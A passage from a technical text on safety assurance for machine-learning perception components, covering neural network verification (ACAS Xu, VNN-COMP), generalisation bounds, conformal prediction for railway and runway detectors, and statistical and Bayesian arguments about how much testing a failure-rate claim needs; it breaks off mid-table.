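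Researchers call the first step bound propagation and the second branch and bound. Large networks are hard to verify because they can require so many splits. Each ReLU neuron is either active or zero, so 300 neurons allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Verification is feasible only when good bounds rule out most of these combinations, so that the verifier doesn't have to check them one by one.

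### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had calculated which manoeuvre to advise in each situation and stored the results in a very large table. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in far less memory, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified them in *Reluplex* (2017). Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to either side, and the system advises the option with the lowest score.

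One property applies when another aircraft is almost straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching fast. In that region, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score. Five ranges of physical quantities define $X$, and a comparison between outputs defines $Y$, so an aviation expert can read the requirement and judge whether it is the right one.

The original study's ten properties give 186 combinations of property and network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first verification runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, each tool had 116 seconds per combination, and three tools solved all 186. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. A counterexample gives engineers an exact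 situation in which the network breaks the requirement, which they can study or use for retraining.

### The scale of current tools

The field is growing quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams, and a year later Ladner and colleagues listed 13 tools. Collins Aerospace contributed some of the 2026 tasks, which use networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings. Seven tools solved all 62 of these tasks.

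Image networks are harder to verify. The largest in the competition is VGG-16, a classifier with 138 million parameters, but the properties to be checked concern only small changes to given photographs. The competition also includes an object detector, but only a reduced version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller core, which works on images of 52 by 52 pixels. A colour image of 1280 by 720 pixels contains about 340 times as many values.

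Kaulen also gave the leading verifier up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers, and it ran out of time on 2,994. Developers had trained all six classifiers to be easy to verify. Such training also lowers accuracy. One classifier for small photographs was right on 83.5% of test images, and the verifier could prove that the answer was both right and stable for 66.0% when the permitted change was 2 steps on a brightness scale of 256. A comparable network that had to withstand changes of 8 steps was right on 57.2% and provably stable on 35.5%.

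A safety case that uses a verifier also has to justify trust in the verifier. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool gave 955 of these answers, and the winning tool gave one. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer in the vehicle rounds its results, so an output close to the limit can cross it. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

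### Why "contains a pedestrian" is not a region

To verify the braking requirement, an engineer would have to write down the set $X$ of all images that contain a pedestrian in the car's path. Sets of inputs can be described this way for ACAS Xu because its inputs are physical quantities. The pedestrian detector's inputs are millions of brightness values, and no known formula over them separates images with a pedestrian from images without one, so the specification paradox applies here too.

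The usual substitute is a small region around one photograph, made up of every image that differs from it by at most a fixed amount at each pixel. A person labels the photograph, and the verifier proves that the network's answer stays the same throughout the region. In the competition's detection task, at least one box must still identify the same object after any permitted change. The region includes the original scene with slight noise, but not the same pedestrian half a metre to the left or in a white coat instead of a black one, because these changes alter many pixels by far more than 8 steps.

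Regions that correspond to physical changes are also often tiny. In a competition task about indoor robots, researchers calculated how each pixel could vary during camera movements of the order of 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees.

A verifier can prove that a network's output is stable in a small region around each of 10,000 photographs, but these proofs don't cover images outside those regions. To assess how the network will handle new images of pedestrians, assessors have to treat the photographs as a sample and estimate how often the output is stable around new images. The safety argument then depends on statistics and on how well the photographs represent conditions on the road.

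One way to avoid the problem is to replace the camera with a second network that generates images, as in a competition task on aircraft taxiing. This network takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and generates the corresponding view for the steering network. Engineers can then state the requirement for the combined network in metres and degrees. The proof covers every image that the second network can generate in the chosen range. Its value for a real taxiway depends on whether real views are among those images, and the proof provides no evidence of that.

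Verification is therefore more useful for other parts of the braking car. If a small network calculates the braking force from distance and speed, its input has only two dimensions, and a verifier could prove that the force is always enough to stop the car. The competition includes similar tasks for controllers whose state has two to six dimensions.

### A bound from a held-out test set

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a network's error rate in use, calculated from its error rate on a sample. The simplest one applies to a test set that nobody used for training or for choosing between networks. Let $e$ be the true error rate, $\hat e$ the share of errors among $n$ independent test examples and $\varepsilon$ a margin. Hoeffding's inequality gives

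$$P(e \geq \hat e+\varepsilon)\;\leq\; e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

where the $e$ on the right is Euler's number. To state with 95% confidence that the true rate exceeds the measured rate by less than $\varepsilon$, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which requires

$$n\;\geq\;\frac{\ln 20}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For $\varepsilon=0.0001$, this is about 150 million examples, or 184 million to exclude errors of that size in both directions. Each tenfold reduction in the margin multiplies the number by a hundred. At the braking example's rate of one encounter every 100 km, 150 million encounters would take 15 billion km of driving.

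The figure is so high because the inequality has to hold for every possible error rate, including rates near 50%, where counts vary most from sample to sample. It does not use the fact that misses are rare. For the 30,000 test encounters without a miss, Hoeffding's inequality supports only a miss rate below 0.7%, while a calculation specific to tests without failures supports the required 0.01%.

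The inequality assumes that the examples are independent, that they come from the same distribution as the situations in use, and that the network is fixed before the test. Consecutive video frames violate the first assumption, because 1,200 frames from one landing approach are closer to a single example than to 1,200 independent ones. Testing a thousand versions of the detector on the same data and keeping the best violates the third, since some versions will look good by luck. A team can correct for this by requiring the bound to hold for all $k$ versions at once. This replaces $\ln 20$ with $\ln(20k)$, which for a thousand versions raises the requirement from 150 million to 495 million examples.

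### Bounds based on the size of the model

Training is itself a choice between versions, and the number of possible versions is enormous. If a team wants to use the error rate on the training data, the allowance has to cover every network that training could have produced. For a finite number $|F|$ of possible networks, the margin at 95% confidence is

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln|F|+\ln 20}{2n}}$$

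VGG-16, for example, has 138 million parameters of 32 bits each, so there are $2^{32\times138{,}000{,}000}$ possible networks, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 3 billion. The usual training set for this network has about 1.3 million photographs, which gives a margin of about 34. Error rates cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it provides no information. The margin would fall below 1 only with more than 1.5 billion photographs.

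More refined measures of model size, such as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension (the largest number of examples that the model can label in every possible way), also grow with the number of parameters and have the same difficulty. An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017) indicates why no calculation of this kind can succeed. They gave photographs random labels, and standard networks learned all of them. With ten classes and random labels, a network is wrong on 90% of new photographs however well it fits the old ones. A bound that depends only on model size and training error must hold in this case, so it must also be at least 90% when the same network fits correct labels equally well.

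Non-vacuous generalisation bounds require either more information, such as which networks training tends to reach, or a held-out test set. Bounds computed from a held-out test set do not depend on the size of the model.

### The proposal by EASA and Daedalean

In their 2020 report *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that developed camera systems for aircraft, examined how a certification process could use these results. Their example is a network that finds the runway during landing. The applicant specifies in advance a margin by which the error rate in operation may exceed the rate measured in development, and an acceptable probability of exceeding that margin. A generalisation bound then relates these two figures to the amount of data and the complexity of the model. The safety assessment can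 start from the measured error rate plus the margin, instead of assuming that the measured rate will hold in operation.

The known bounds are loose for large networks, as EASA and Daedalean acknowledge, so their proposal is more useful for organising the evidence than for bounding the error. The bound holds only if the data come from the operational design domain in the right proportions and the test data are separate from the training data, so the applicant must show both. A second report in 2021 extended the approach to detecting other aircraft and to the steps after training, such as converting the network to run on airborne hardware.

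Even under the proposal, Hoeffding's inequality requires 150 million landings for a margin of 0.0001 if each landing counts as one independent example. An applicant would therefore have to accept a wider margin for the network and rely on other parts of the system to catch its errors.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the network unchanged but replaces its single answer with a set of answers, such as a range of distances or an enlarged box. The method calculates how large this set must be to include the true answer at a chosen rate.

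The most common version is split conformal prediction, which Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, set out as follows for an error level $\alpha$:

1. Divide the available data into a training part and a calibration part with $n$ examples.
2. Train the network on the training part only. A network that someone else has already trained will also do.
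3. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$, which is high when answer $y$ fits badly with the network's output for input $x$. Calculate it for every calibration example with its true answer.
4. Sort the $n$ scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $q$.
5. For a new input $x$, output every answer $y$ with $s(x,y)\leq q$.

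Suppose the braking team has 99 recorded encounters for calibration and accepts an error level of 10%. It scores each encounter as 1 minus the detector's highest confidence during the approach. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, since $\lceil 100\times0.9\rceil = 90$. If that score is 0.72, the car must treat an object as a possible pedestrian whenever the confidence reaches 0.28.

The coverage theorem states that

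$$P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\big)\;\geq\;1-\alpha$$

where $C(X_{n+1})$ is the set for a new input and $Y_{n+1}$ the true answer. If no two scores are equal, the probability is also at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, so the sets are hardly more cautious than necessary. The proof needs only that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions among the scores. In the example, the probability that it is among the lowest 90 of 100 is 90%.

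The theorem holds for any network, so a bad detector has the same guarantee as a good one. However, the bad detector's confidence threshold will be so low that the car brakes for shadows and bollards, and the procedure does not limit this unnecessary braking.

### The error level that the requirement needs

For the requirement of 1 miss in 10,000, the position in step 4 is $\lceil (n+1)\times0.9999\rceil$. This position cannot exceed $n$, so $n$ must be at least 9,999 encounters. With fewer, the only set that satisfies the theorem contains every possible answer, and the car would have to brake all the time. With exactly 9,999, $q$ is the highest score, so the encounter in which the detector was least confident determines the threshold for every car.

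Even then, as Andéol and colleagues point out, the guarantee holds only on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the collection of calibration data. A manufacturer collects the data once. If the scores vary continuously, the probability that the resulting miss rate exceeds $p$ is $(1-p)^{9999}$. For $p=0.0001$, this means that 37% of manufacturers who followed the procedure correctly would exceed the limit, and 5% would have a miss rate above 3 in 10,000. If the team keeps the highest score as its threshold but uses about 30,000 encounters, the probability of exceeding 1 in 10,000 falls to 5%.

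### Coverage on average and coverage in each case

The average also extends over conditions. Suppose that 95% of frames come from daytime and 5% from night, and that a method with a target of 90% covers the true answer in 94% of the day frames and 14% of the night frames. The overall coverage is

$$0.95\times0.94+0.05\times0.14=0.90$$

and the guarantee holds exactly as promised, although the system is almost useless at night.

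A safety engineer would prefer a guarantee for each individual input, such as a 90% probability that the prediction set for a particular image contains the truth. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can provide this without assumptions about the data. When inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input has a positive probability of recurring, a method that guarantees coverage at almost every input for every possible distribution must produce prediction intervals of infinite expected length. This is because no calibration example has exactly the same input as the new case. Without an assumption that similar images have similar answers, the calibration examples carry no information about the new case, however many are collected.

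If the team calibrates separately for day and night, each group receives its own value of $q$ and its own guarantee. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, note that such guarantees become uninformative when a group has little data. At an error level of 0.0001, every group needs its own 9,999 examples. If 5% of frames are recorded at night, an unselected recording must contain about 200,000 frames to supply enough night examples. Dividing the data further by weather and type of road user quickly makes the amount of data required unmanageable. The team must also know the groups beforehand, which it did not in the case of the wheelchair users.

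### When calibration and use differ

If the cars meet a different mix of situations from the one in the calibration data, the examples are no longer exchangeable and the theorem does not apply. In the day-and-night example, a taxi company that records half its frames at night would get coverage of $0.5\times0.94+0.5\times0.14$, or 54%, from a system correctly certified at 90%.

Reweighting can restore the guarantee if only the frequency of the inputs has changed and each kind of input still leads to the same answers. Each calibration example gets a weight equal to the frequency of its kind of input in use divided by that kind's frequency in calibration. For the taxi company, a day frame has a weight of $0.5/0.95$, about 0.53, and a night frame has a weight of $0.5/0.05$, which is 10. The team then chooses $q$ so that the required share of the total weight, rather than of the examples, lies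 at or below it.

The correction reduces the effective amount of calibration data. If 500 of 10,000 calibration frames came from night and carried half of the total weight, the whole set would be worth only about 1,900 equally weighted frames by a standard formula. Overall coverage returns to 90% for the new mix, but coverage at night can still be much lower than by day. The team also needs to know the new frequencies, which it usually has to estimate. If the calibration data contain no snow, no weighting can correct for that, because calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Patel and Jung also cite results that limit how much coverage is lost when the data are not exchangeable, but to use such a limit, the team must know how much the two situations differ.

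### Conformal risk control and Learn then Test

Whether a set contains the complete truth is often too crude a question. A box that cuts off a pedestrian's foot counts as a failure just like a box around a tree. Conformal risk control generalises the method to any loss between fixed limits that can only shrink as the sets grow, such as the share of pedestrians outside all boxes. A parameter $\lambda$ controls the size of the sets. For each value, the team calculates the average loss $\hat R(\lambda)$ on the $n$ calibration examples and then chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

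$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\;\leq\;\alpha$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss. The second term treats the next example as if it were the worst possible. With 999 examples, a maximum loss of 1 and a limit of 10%, the average loss in calibration may be at most 9.91%. The expected loss on a new example is then at most 10%. As with ordinary conformal prediction, the promise concerns an average over calibrations, and a particular calibration can exceed the limit.

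Learn then Test selects a threshold whose true error rate is within a limit $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. As Patel and Jung describe it, the team fixes a list of candidate thresholds in advance and orders them from most to least cautious. For each candidate in turn, it tests the hypothesis that the true error rate is above $\alpha$. The candidate passes if, under that hypothesis, the probability of data at least as good as those observed is at most $\delta$. The team stops at the first failure and selects the last candidate that passed.

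In an invented example, the limit is 5%, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the team has 1,000 independent examples. Using Hoeffding's inequality as the test, a candidate passes if its measured error rate is at most 1.1%. If four candidates have rates of 0.4%, 0.9%, 1.6% and 1.0%, the team selects the second. The fourth would also have passed, but testing stops when the third fails. Testing in this fixed order keeps the total error probability at $\delta$ despite the repeated tests. The test that Patel and Jung use takes better account of low error rates and would allow a measured rate of about 3.5% here.

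Learn then Test requires independent examples from one distribution, a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Frames from one recording are not independent, so the effective sample size may be the number of recordings. The guarantee also applies only to the conditions in which the team selected the threshold, and a LiDAR detector's threshold can fail in new conditions.

### Railway signals

Conformal prediction can enlarge the boxes an object detector produces so that they contain the whole object at a chosen rate. Two studies of French railway signals, with co-authors from the railway company SNCF, tried this on video frames filmed from the driver's position.

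Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, used 1,395 images from 25 railway lines. The nonconformity scores measured how far each side of the true box extended beyond the predicted one. The method set a separate margin for each of the four sides at a quarter of the permitted error level, a correction that is safe but makes the margins somewhat larger than necessary. The target was to enclose 90% of the detected signals completely. The detector's original boxes enclosed only 10.6%. Margins in pixels raised this share to 92.1%, and margins proportional to the box size raised it to 89.4%. The proportional margins increased the area of the boxes to 2.26 times the original on average.

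Their larger study, *Confident Object Detection*, covered 3,414 images from 41 lines and three detectors, two of which were also tested after further training on railway images. It added a single score for the side with the largest error, which avoids the wasteful correction and usually made the boxes smaller. Coverage ranged from 92% to 100%, again with a target of 90%.

These percentages leave out every signal the detector missed, because an undetected signal has no box to enlarge. If the road detector with a recall of 0.65 from the earlier example had 90% coverage of this kind, its boxes would completely enclose only about 59% of the people in the images. Andéol and colleagues note that a detector can appear better by detecting fewer objects. One version of YOLOv5 needed the smallest margins in their comparison because it reported few boxes, and those were accurate.

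They therefore also calculated guarantees for whole images, in which missed signals count as errors. For two of the three original detectors, no margin was large enough, because they had reported no signal in too many images and a margin can only enlarge boxes that a detector has reported. Under the strictest criterion, which required the boxes to cover at least three quarters of the signals in 90% of images, the version of YOLOv5 that had looked best needed boxes about 26 times as wide and high as the originals. Another detector, DiffusionDet, needed boxes nearly 10 times as wide and high. When the target was instead to cover 90% of each signal's area on average, conformal risk control reduced DiffusionDet's factor to about 1.6. Most of the measured risks were close to the target, but one detector covered 87% instead of 90%. A single shortfall does not contradict the guarantee, which holds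 only on average, but this one is about twice as large as the typical variation for 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test images.

The researchers selected frames by running an existing detector at a low confidence threshold, so signals that this detector missed completely were less likely to enter the dataset. The failures that matter most may therefore be under-represented. Images from one line also share a camera and often the weather, so for a train on a new line, the evidence is closer to 41 independent examples than to 3,414.

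### Runway detection

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a landing system of the kind EASA and Daedalean had considered. The detector draws a box around the runway, the system crops the image to that box, and a later step locates the runway's corners and calculates the aircraft's position from them. Cutting off a corner can therefore spoil the calculation, and too large a box makes it less precise.

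The team trained two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on synthetic images from a public dataset. It set aside 2,315 real and synthetic images for testing and used some of these for the conformal experiments. The detectors scored 97 and 98 out of 100 on the usual measure of overlap, but only about 1 on a stricter measure, under which a box counts as correct only if it contains the whole runway. Adding conformal margins to the boxes raised the strict score to between 53 and 57 and lowered the usual score to between 93 and 97.

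| Study | Target | Achieved | Enlargement of the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway signals, 1,395 images | 90% | 89.4% and 92.1% | Area × 2.26 (proportional margins) |
| Railway signals, 3,414 images | 90% | 92–100% | Width and height × 1.33 to 1.96 |
| Runways, 2,315 test images | 70% | 73.9–77.1% | Width and height × 1.11 to 1.16 |

All coverage figures in the table include only detected objects. The runway margins are small, averaging 7 to 12 pixels, but the target coverage was also much lower. At 77% coverage, nearly one box in four still cuts off part of the runway. The guarantee applies to single images, not to a whole landing approach. Zouzou and colleagues state that it depends on calibration data that match the conditions of use. Calibration on synthetic images alone would therefore not carry over to a real camera.

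None of these experiments comes near the requirement in the braking example, and they use too little data to meet it. With the 1,914 calibration images of the larger railway study, conformal risk control cannot guarantee an average loss below 1 in 1,915, even if the detector makes no errors on them. Andéol and colleagues think conformal prediction alone is unlikely to reach sufficiently low risks. In the systems they describe, it can more realistically be used to set the margin that one component passes to the next, with a known failure rate that the rest of the system must be able to tolerate.

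## Statistical testing: how many trials a failure-rate claim needs

In the braking example, 30,000 encounters without a failure support an upper limit of 0.01% on the failure rate. That limit comes from the calculation for tests with no failures, which is the simplest way to turn a test result into a claim about a failure rate. Most estimates of how far a driverless car must drive before anyone can call it safe start from this calculation.

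### The zero-failure bound and the rule of three

Suppose the detector misses each encounter with the same probability $p$, whatever happened in the others. The probability of $n$ encounters without a miss is then $(1-p)^n$. The team wants evidence that $p$ is below the limit $p_0=0.0001$. If $p$ were at or above the limit, a clean test would have a probability of at most $(1-p_0)^n$, so the team makes the test long enough to push this figure down to 5%:

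$$(1-p_0)^n\leq 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\;\geq\;\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)}=29{,}956$$

For small $p_0$, $\ln(1-p_0)$ is almost exactly $-p_0$, and $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. At 95% confidence, the test therefore needs about $3/p_0$ trials, and after $n$ trials without a failure the upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. A limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% has a smaller effect, increasing the number of trials for $p_0 = 10^{-4}$ from 29,956 to about 46,000. At one encounter every 100 km, 29,956 encounters take about 3 million km.

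The 95% confidence level means that a detector with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most once in twenty times. It is not the probability that this particular detector meets the limit, which also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

If misses occur, the team calculates the probability of seeing that many or fewer when the true miss rate equals the limit, and again requires this probability to be at most 5%.

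| Misses in the test | Encounters needed | Miss rate observed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 0 |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 1 in 47,400 |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 1 in 31,500 |
| 5 | about 105,000 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 10 | about 170,000 | 1 in 17,000 |

The team has to choose its row before the test starts. If it plans 29,956 encounters, sees one miss and then extends the test to 47,400, it gives a bad detector two chances to pass. A detector exactly at the limit would then have a 7.6% probability of passing instead of 5%.

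The short test also rejects many good detectors. A detector that misses 1 encounter in 20,000, half the rate the requirement allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 encounters without a miss. Even a detector that misses at a tenth of the allowed rate fails about one test in four. A manufacturer therefore needs either a detector far better than the requirement or the budget for a much longer test.

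### The limits of testing

Driving three million kilometres is expensive but possible. For the strictest requirements, the same reasoning gives impossibly long tests, as two papers from 1993 showed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight-control computers, whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must be no more than $10^{-9}$. A computer that just meets this requirement has a mean time to failure of about $10^{10}$ hours. Running one computer until it fails would take 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 side by side until one fails would still take 114 years. Stopping at the first failure is the shortest test of this kind, and it leaves a large probability of a wrong verdict.

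Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, assumed that the software fails with the same probability on every input and that the test reproduces real operating conditions. Both assumptions make the failure probability easier to estimate. If it changed during a mission, testers would have to estimate it separately for each stage.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer without any prior knowledge should expect after a time $t_0$ without failures. Assuming a constant failure rate and a test that represents actual use, they derived the probability of a further failure-free time $t$:

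$$P(\text{no failure for a further } t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After a failure-free period, there is therefore a 50% chance that the next period of the same length will also be failure-free. An observer must see $10^9$ hours of failure-free operation before there is a 50% chance of another $10^9$ hours without failure. In the braking example, 30,000 clean encounters give a 50% chance that the next 30,000 will also be clean, but a 95% chance for only the next 1,579.

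Prior knowledge improves these figures, but then most of the conclusion comes from the prior knowledge. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to give it even odds of surviving a million must essentially have believed before the test that it would last that long. They did not regard such requirements as absurd. At $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure during a 30-year lifetime, and the system is only one of many on board.

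Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure bound to road deaths for the American research organisation RAND. The fatality rate of human drivers in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by this rate gives about 275 million miles, which a driverless car would have to cover without a fatality to match human drivers at 95% confidence. To show that a car whose record is 20% better than theirs really is safer, the method needs about 5 billion miles, on which some 43 fatalities would occur. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the test fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. (Minor crashes are much more frequent, so the records of driverless fleets can support comparisons of crash rates far sooner.)

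The RAND calculation treats every mile as an independent trial with the same probability of a fatality. This assumes that neither the car's software nor its surroundings change over hundreds of millions of miles. It also leaves out anything the developers learned about the car before it went on the road.

Statistical testing may still be feasible for a component with a more modest target. Butler and Finelli also found an exception for systems that rarely have to act and are quick to test. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their requirement falls from over a million years to 1.32 years. The pedestrian detector has some of this advantage, because a computer could replay 29,956 recorded encounters of five seconds each in under two days. However, cars must first drive 3 million km to record the encounters, and someone must determine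 where the pedestrians were.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a later review of the debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who had credited them with setting a fixed limit on what testing can support, such as $10^{-4}$ failures per demand. The failure rate a test can support depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. They also noted that cheap simulation had made very long tests feasible, so the doubt is now whether the test equipment is correct and whether each result is reliably judged a pass or a failure.

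### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference can take prior knowledge into account. The assessor describes their belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. This usually requires a complete distribution, but no assessor can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. Assessors therefore tend to choose a mathematically convenient curve without justifying its shape. When testing produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on that shape.

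Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extend a method that avoids this choice, conservative Bayesian inference. It has three steps:

1. The assessor states only what they can justify, for example a 90% belief that the miss rate is at most 1 in a million. They may also state a floor below which no real system could go.
2. Among all the priors that fit this statement, a theorem identifies the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test.
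3. The assessor updates that worst prior on the test results.

If the test is clean, the worst prior has only two points. It places the 90% exactly at 1 in a million, the highest rate that the statement allows for a good detector, because a clean test supports this rate less than any lower one. It places the other 10% just above the limit of 1 in 10,000, because a detector that is barely unacceptable has the best chance of passing by luck. With $\theta$ for the 90%, $\epsilon$ for 1 in a million and $p_0$ for the limit, the confidence after $n$ clean encounters is at least

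$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p_0)^n}$$

This reaches 95% after 7,548 encounters, about a quarter of what the zero-failure bound requires. With a prior belief of 50% instead of 90%, it takes about 29,700 encounters, and with 10% it takes about 51,900, so a doubtful assessor needs more testing than the classical method prescribes. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than 1 in a million, because the assessor never said that the detector might be better than that.

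Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the RAND question. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million fatality-free miles, instead of 275 million, to claim with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out only 10% sure needs 476 million.

Driving 69 million miles without a fatality raises the confidence only from 90% to 95%, because a car just worse than human drivers would have a 47% chance of doing the same. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this initial confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They acknowledge that how to support beliefs of the required strength is still an open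 question.

A good record with earlier products would be weak evidence for this belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all $n$ of its previous applications, an observer with no other knowledge should expect it to succeed next time with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Reaching 90% takes eight earlier successes. In this case, each success would be a car a hundred times safer than human drivers, and showing that for one car takes about 27 billion fatality-free miles under the zero-failure bound.

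### After a failure

The reduction in required miles disappears after a single fatality. The figure from Zhao and colleagues' formula rises from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles, while the classical figure rises only from 275 million to about 435 million. After 43 fatalities, a claim that the rate is 20% below the human rate requires 79 billion miles under their formula, compared with 6.4 billion under a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible.

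The worst prior depends on the evidence. The assessor was 90% confident that the car was at least a hundred times safer than human drivers, but did not say how much safer. In their example, Zhao and colleagues set a floor of $10^{-15}$ fatalities per mile as the lowest possible rate, to allow for causes such as a tyre failing on a motorway. After a fatality, the worst prior places all 90% at that floor. A car that safe would almost never have a fatal accident within a billion miles, so the accident is strong evidence that the car is not that safe, and the favourable belief loses nearly all its weight. The floor therefore has a large effect on the result after a fatality, although it had practically no effect when the test was free of fatalities.

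A prior that is conservative for one question can be optimistic for another. The prior that gives the lowest confidence that the failure rate is below a limit differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show that using either prior in place of the other produces results that are too favourable.

### Logs that do not record the type of failure

How conservative the method is also depends on how much detail the records contain. A detector can miss a pedestrian or report one who isn't there, but the log may record only that an error occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines whether conservative Bayesian inference remains conservative with such a log.

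In their example, a monitor in a driverless car either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The assessor is 90% sure that it makes at most $1.09\times10^{-10}$ errors per decision, counting false alarms and misses together, and assumes that each type has a probability of at least $10^{-15}$. The type makes no difference until an error occurs. Suppose the monitor makes about $9\times10^{11}$ correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in a limit slightly above the assessor's target, and then makes one error. To regain 95% confidence, an assessor who knows the type of error needs about $10^{13}$ further correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as one who knows only that an error occurred.

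Suppose the error was a false alarm. The assessor's beliefs allow for a good monitor whose errors are almost all misses. False alarms would be extremely rare in such a monitor, so seeing one is strong evidence against the monitor being good. If the log records only "error", the error could have been one of the expected misses, and the assessor can still believe the monitor is good. The less informed assessor therefore demands far too little evidence, despite having followed a cautious method correctly.

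The gap is so large here because the claimed limit is less than 1% above the target. For a limit a hundred times looser than the target, the same formulas give requirements that differ by only about 5% between the two assessors. If the assessor can justify a floor only for the total error rate and not for each type, a single error of known type reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and further operation cannot restore it. The targets in the study are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad did not derive them from accident rates.

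The best remedy is to record the type of each failure. If that is no longer possible, the assessor can calculate the confidence for every possible split between false alarms and misses, and use the lowest result. Two failures, for example, could be two false alarms, two misses, or one of each.

### Trials that are not independent

All these calculations quantify doubt that comes from chance in the sample. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in safety argument templates prepared for the British defence laboratory Dstl, separate this from doubt about whether the assumptions are true. Two assumptions fail particularly often in tests of learned components.

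The first assumption to check is that the trials are independent. Successive images of one pedestrian are not, and neither are the frames of one landing approach. At twelve images per encounter, 29,956 images cover only about 2,500 encounters. If none of those encounters contains a miss, they support a claim that the miss rate is at most about 1 in 830.

Encounters can depend on each other too. Suppose the 29,956 encounters come from 300 drives with about 100 encounters each. The detector misses nobody on most drives, but it misses 1 person in 10 on the few drives with a low sun ahead. Such a drive would almost certainly produce a miss among its 100 encounters. A test with no misses therefore shows that none of the 300 drives was of this kind, but by the rule of three, 1% of all drives still could be. The overall miss rate could then be 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, even though 29,956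 encounters would be enough if they were independent.

The team has to spread the test over more days, streets and seasons, because more encounters on the same drives would not help. If it suspects that conditions on a drive determine the result, it should count each drive, rather than each encounter, as one trial.

Salako and Muhammad tested how sensitive their method is to the assumption that results are independent. They allowed each result to depend on the previous one and let the assessor state how strongly they believe in independence. If the assessor has any doubt, the guaranteed confidence first rises as clean results accumulate, but eventually falls and approaches zero, because an unreliable system operating in persistently easy conditions would also be expected to produce a very long clean run. In their example, the results stayed close to those of the simple model for longer when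 the assessor was nearly certain of independence.

### A test mix that differs from use

The remaining assumption is that the test follows the operational profile, meaning that it contains each kind of situation in the same proportion as actual use. In the earlier example of fog at dusk, the mix of conditions alone determined whether the detector passed. In the next invented example, we can also calculate how much evidence a clean test with one mix provides about performance under another.

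| Situation | Miss rate | Share in the dry city | Share in the wet city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry weather | 1 in 50,000 | 92% | 65% |
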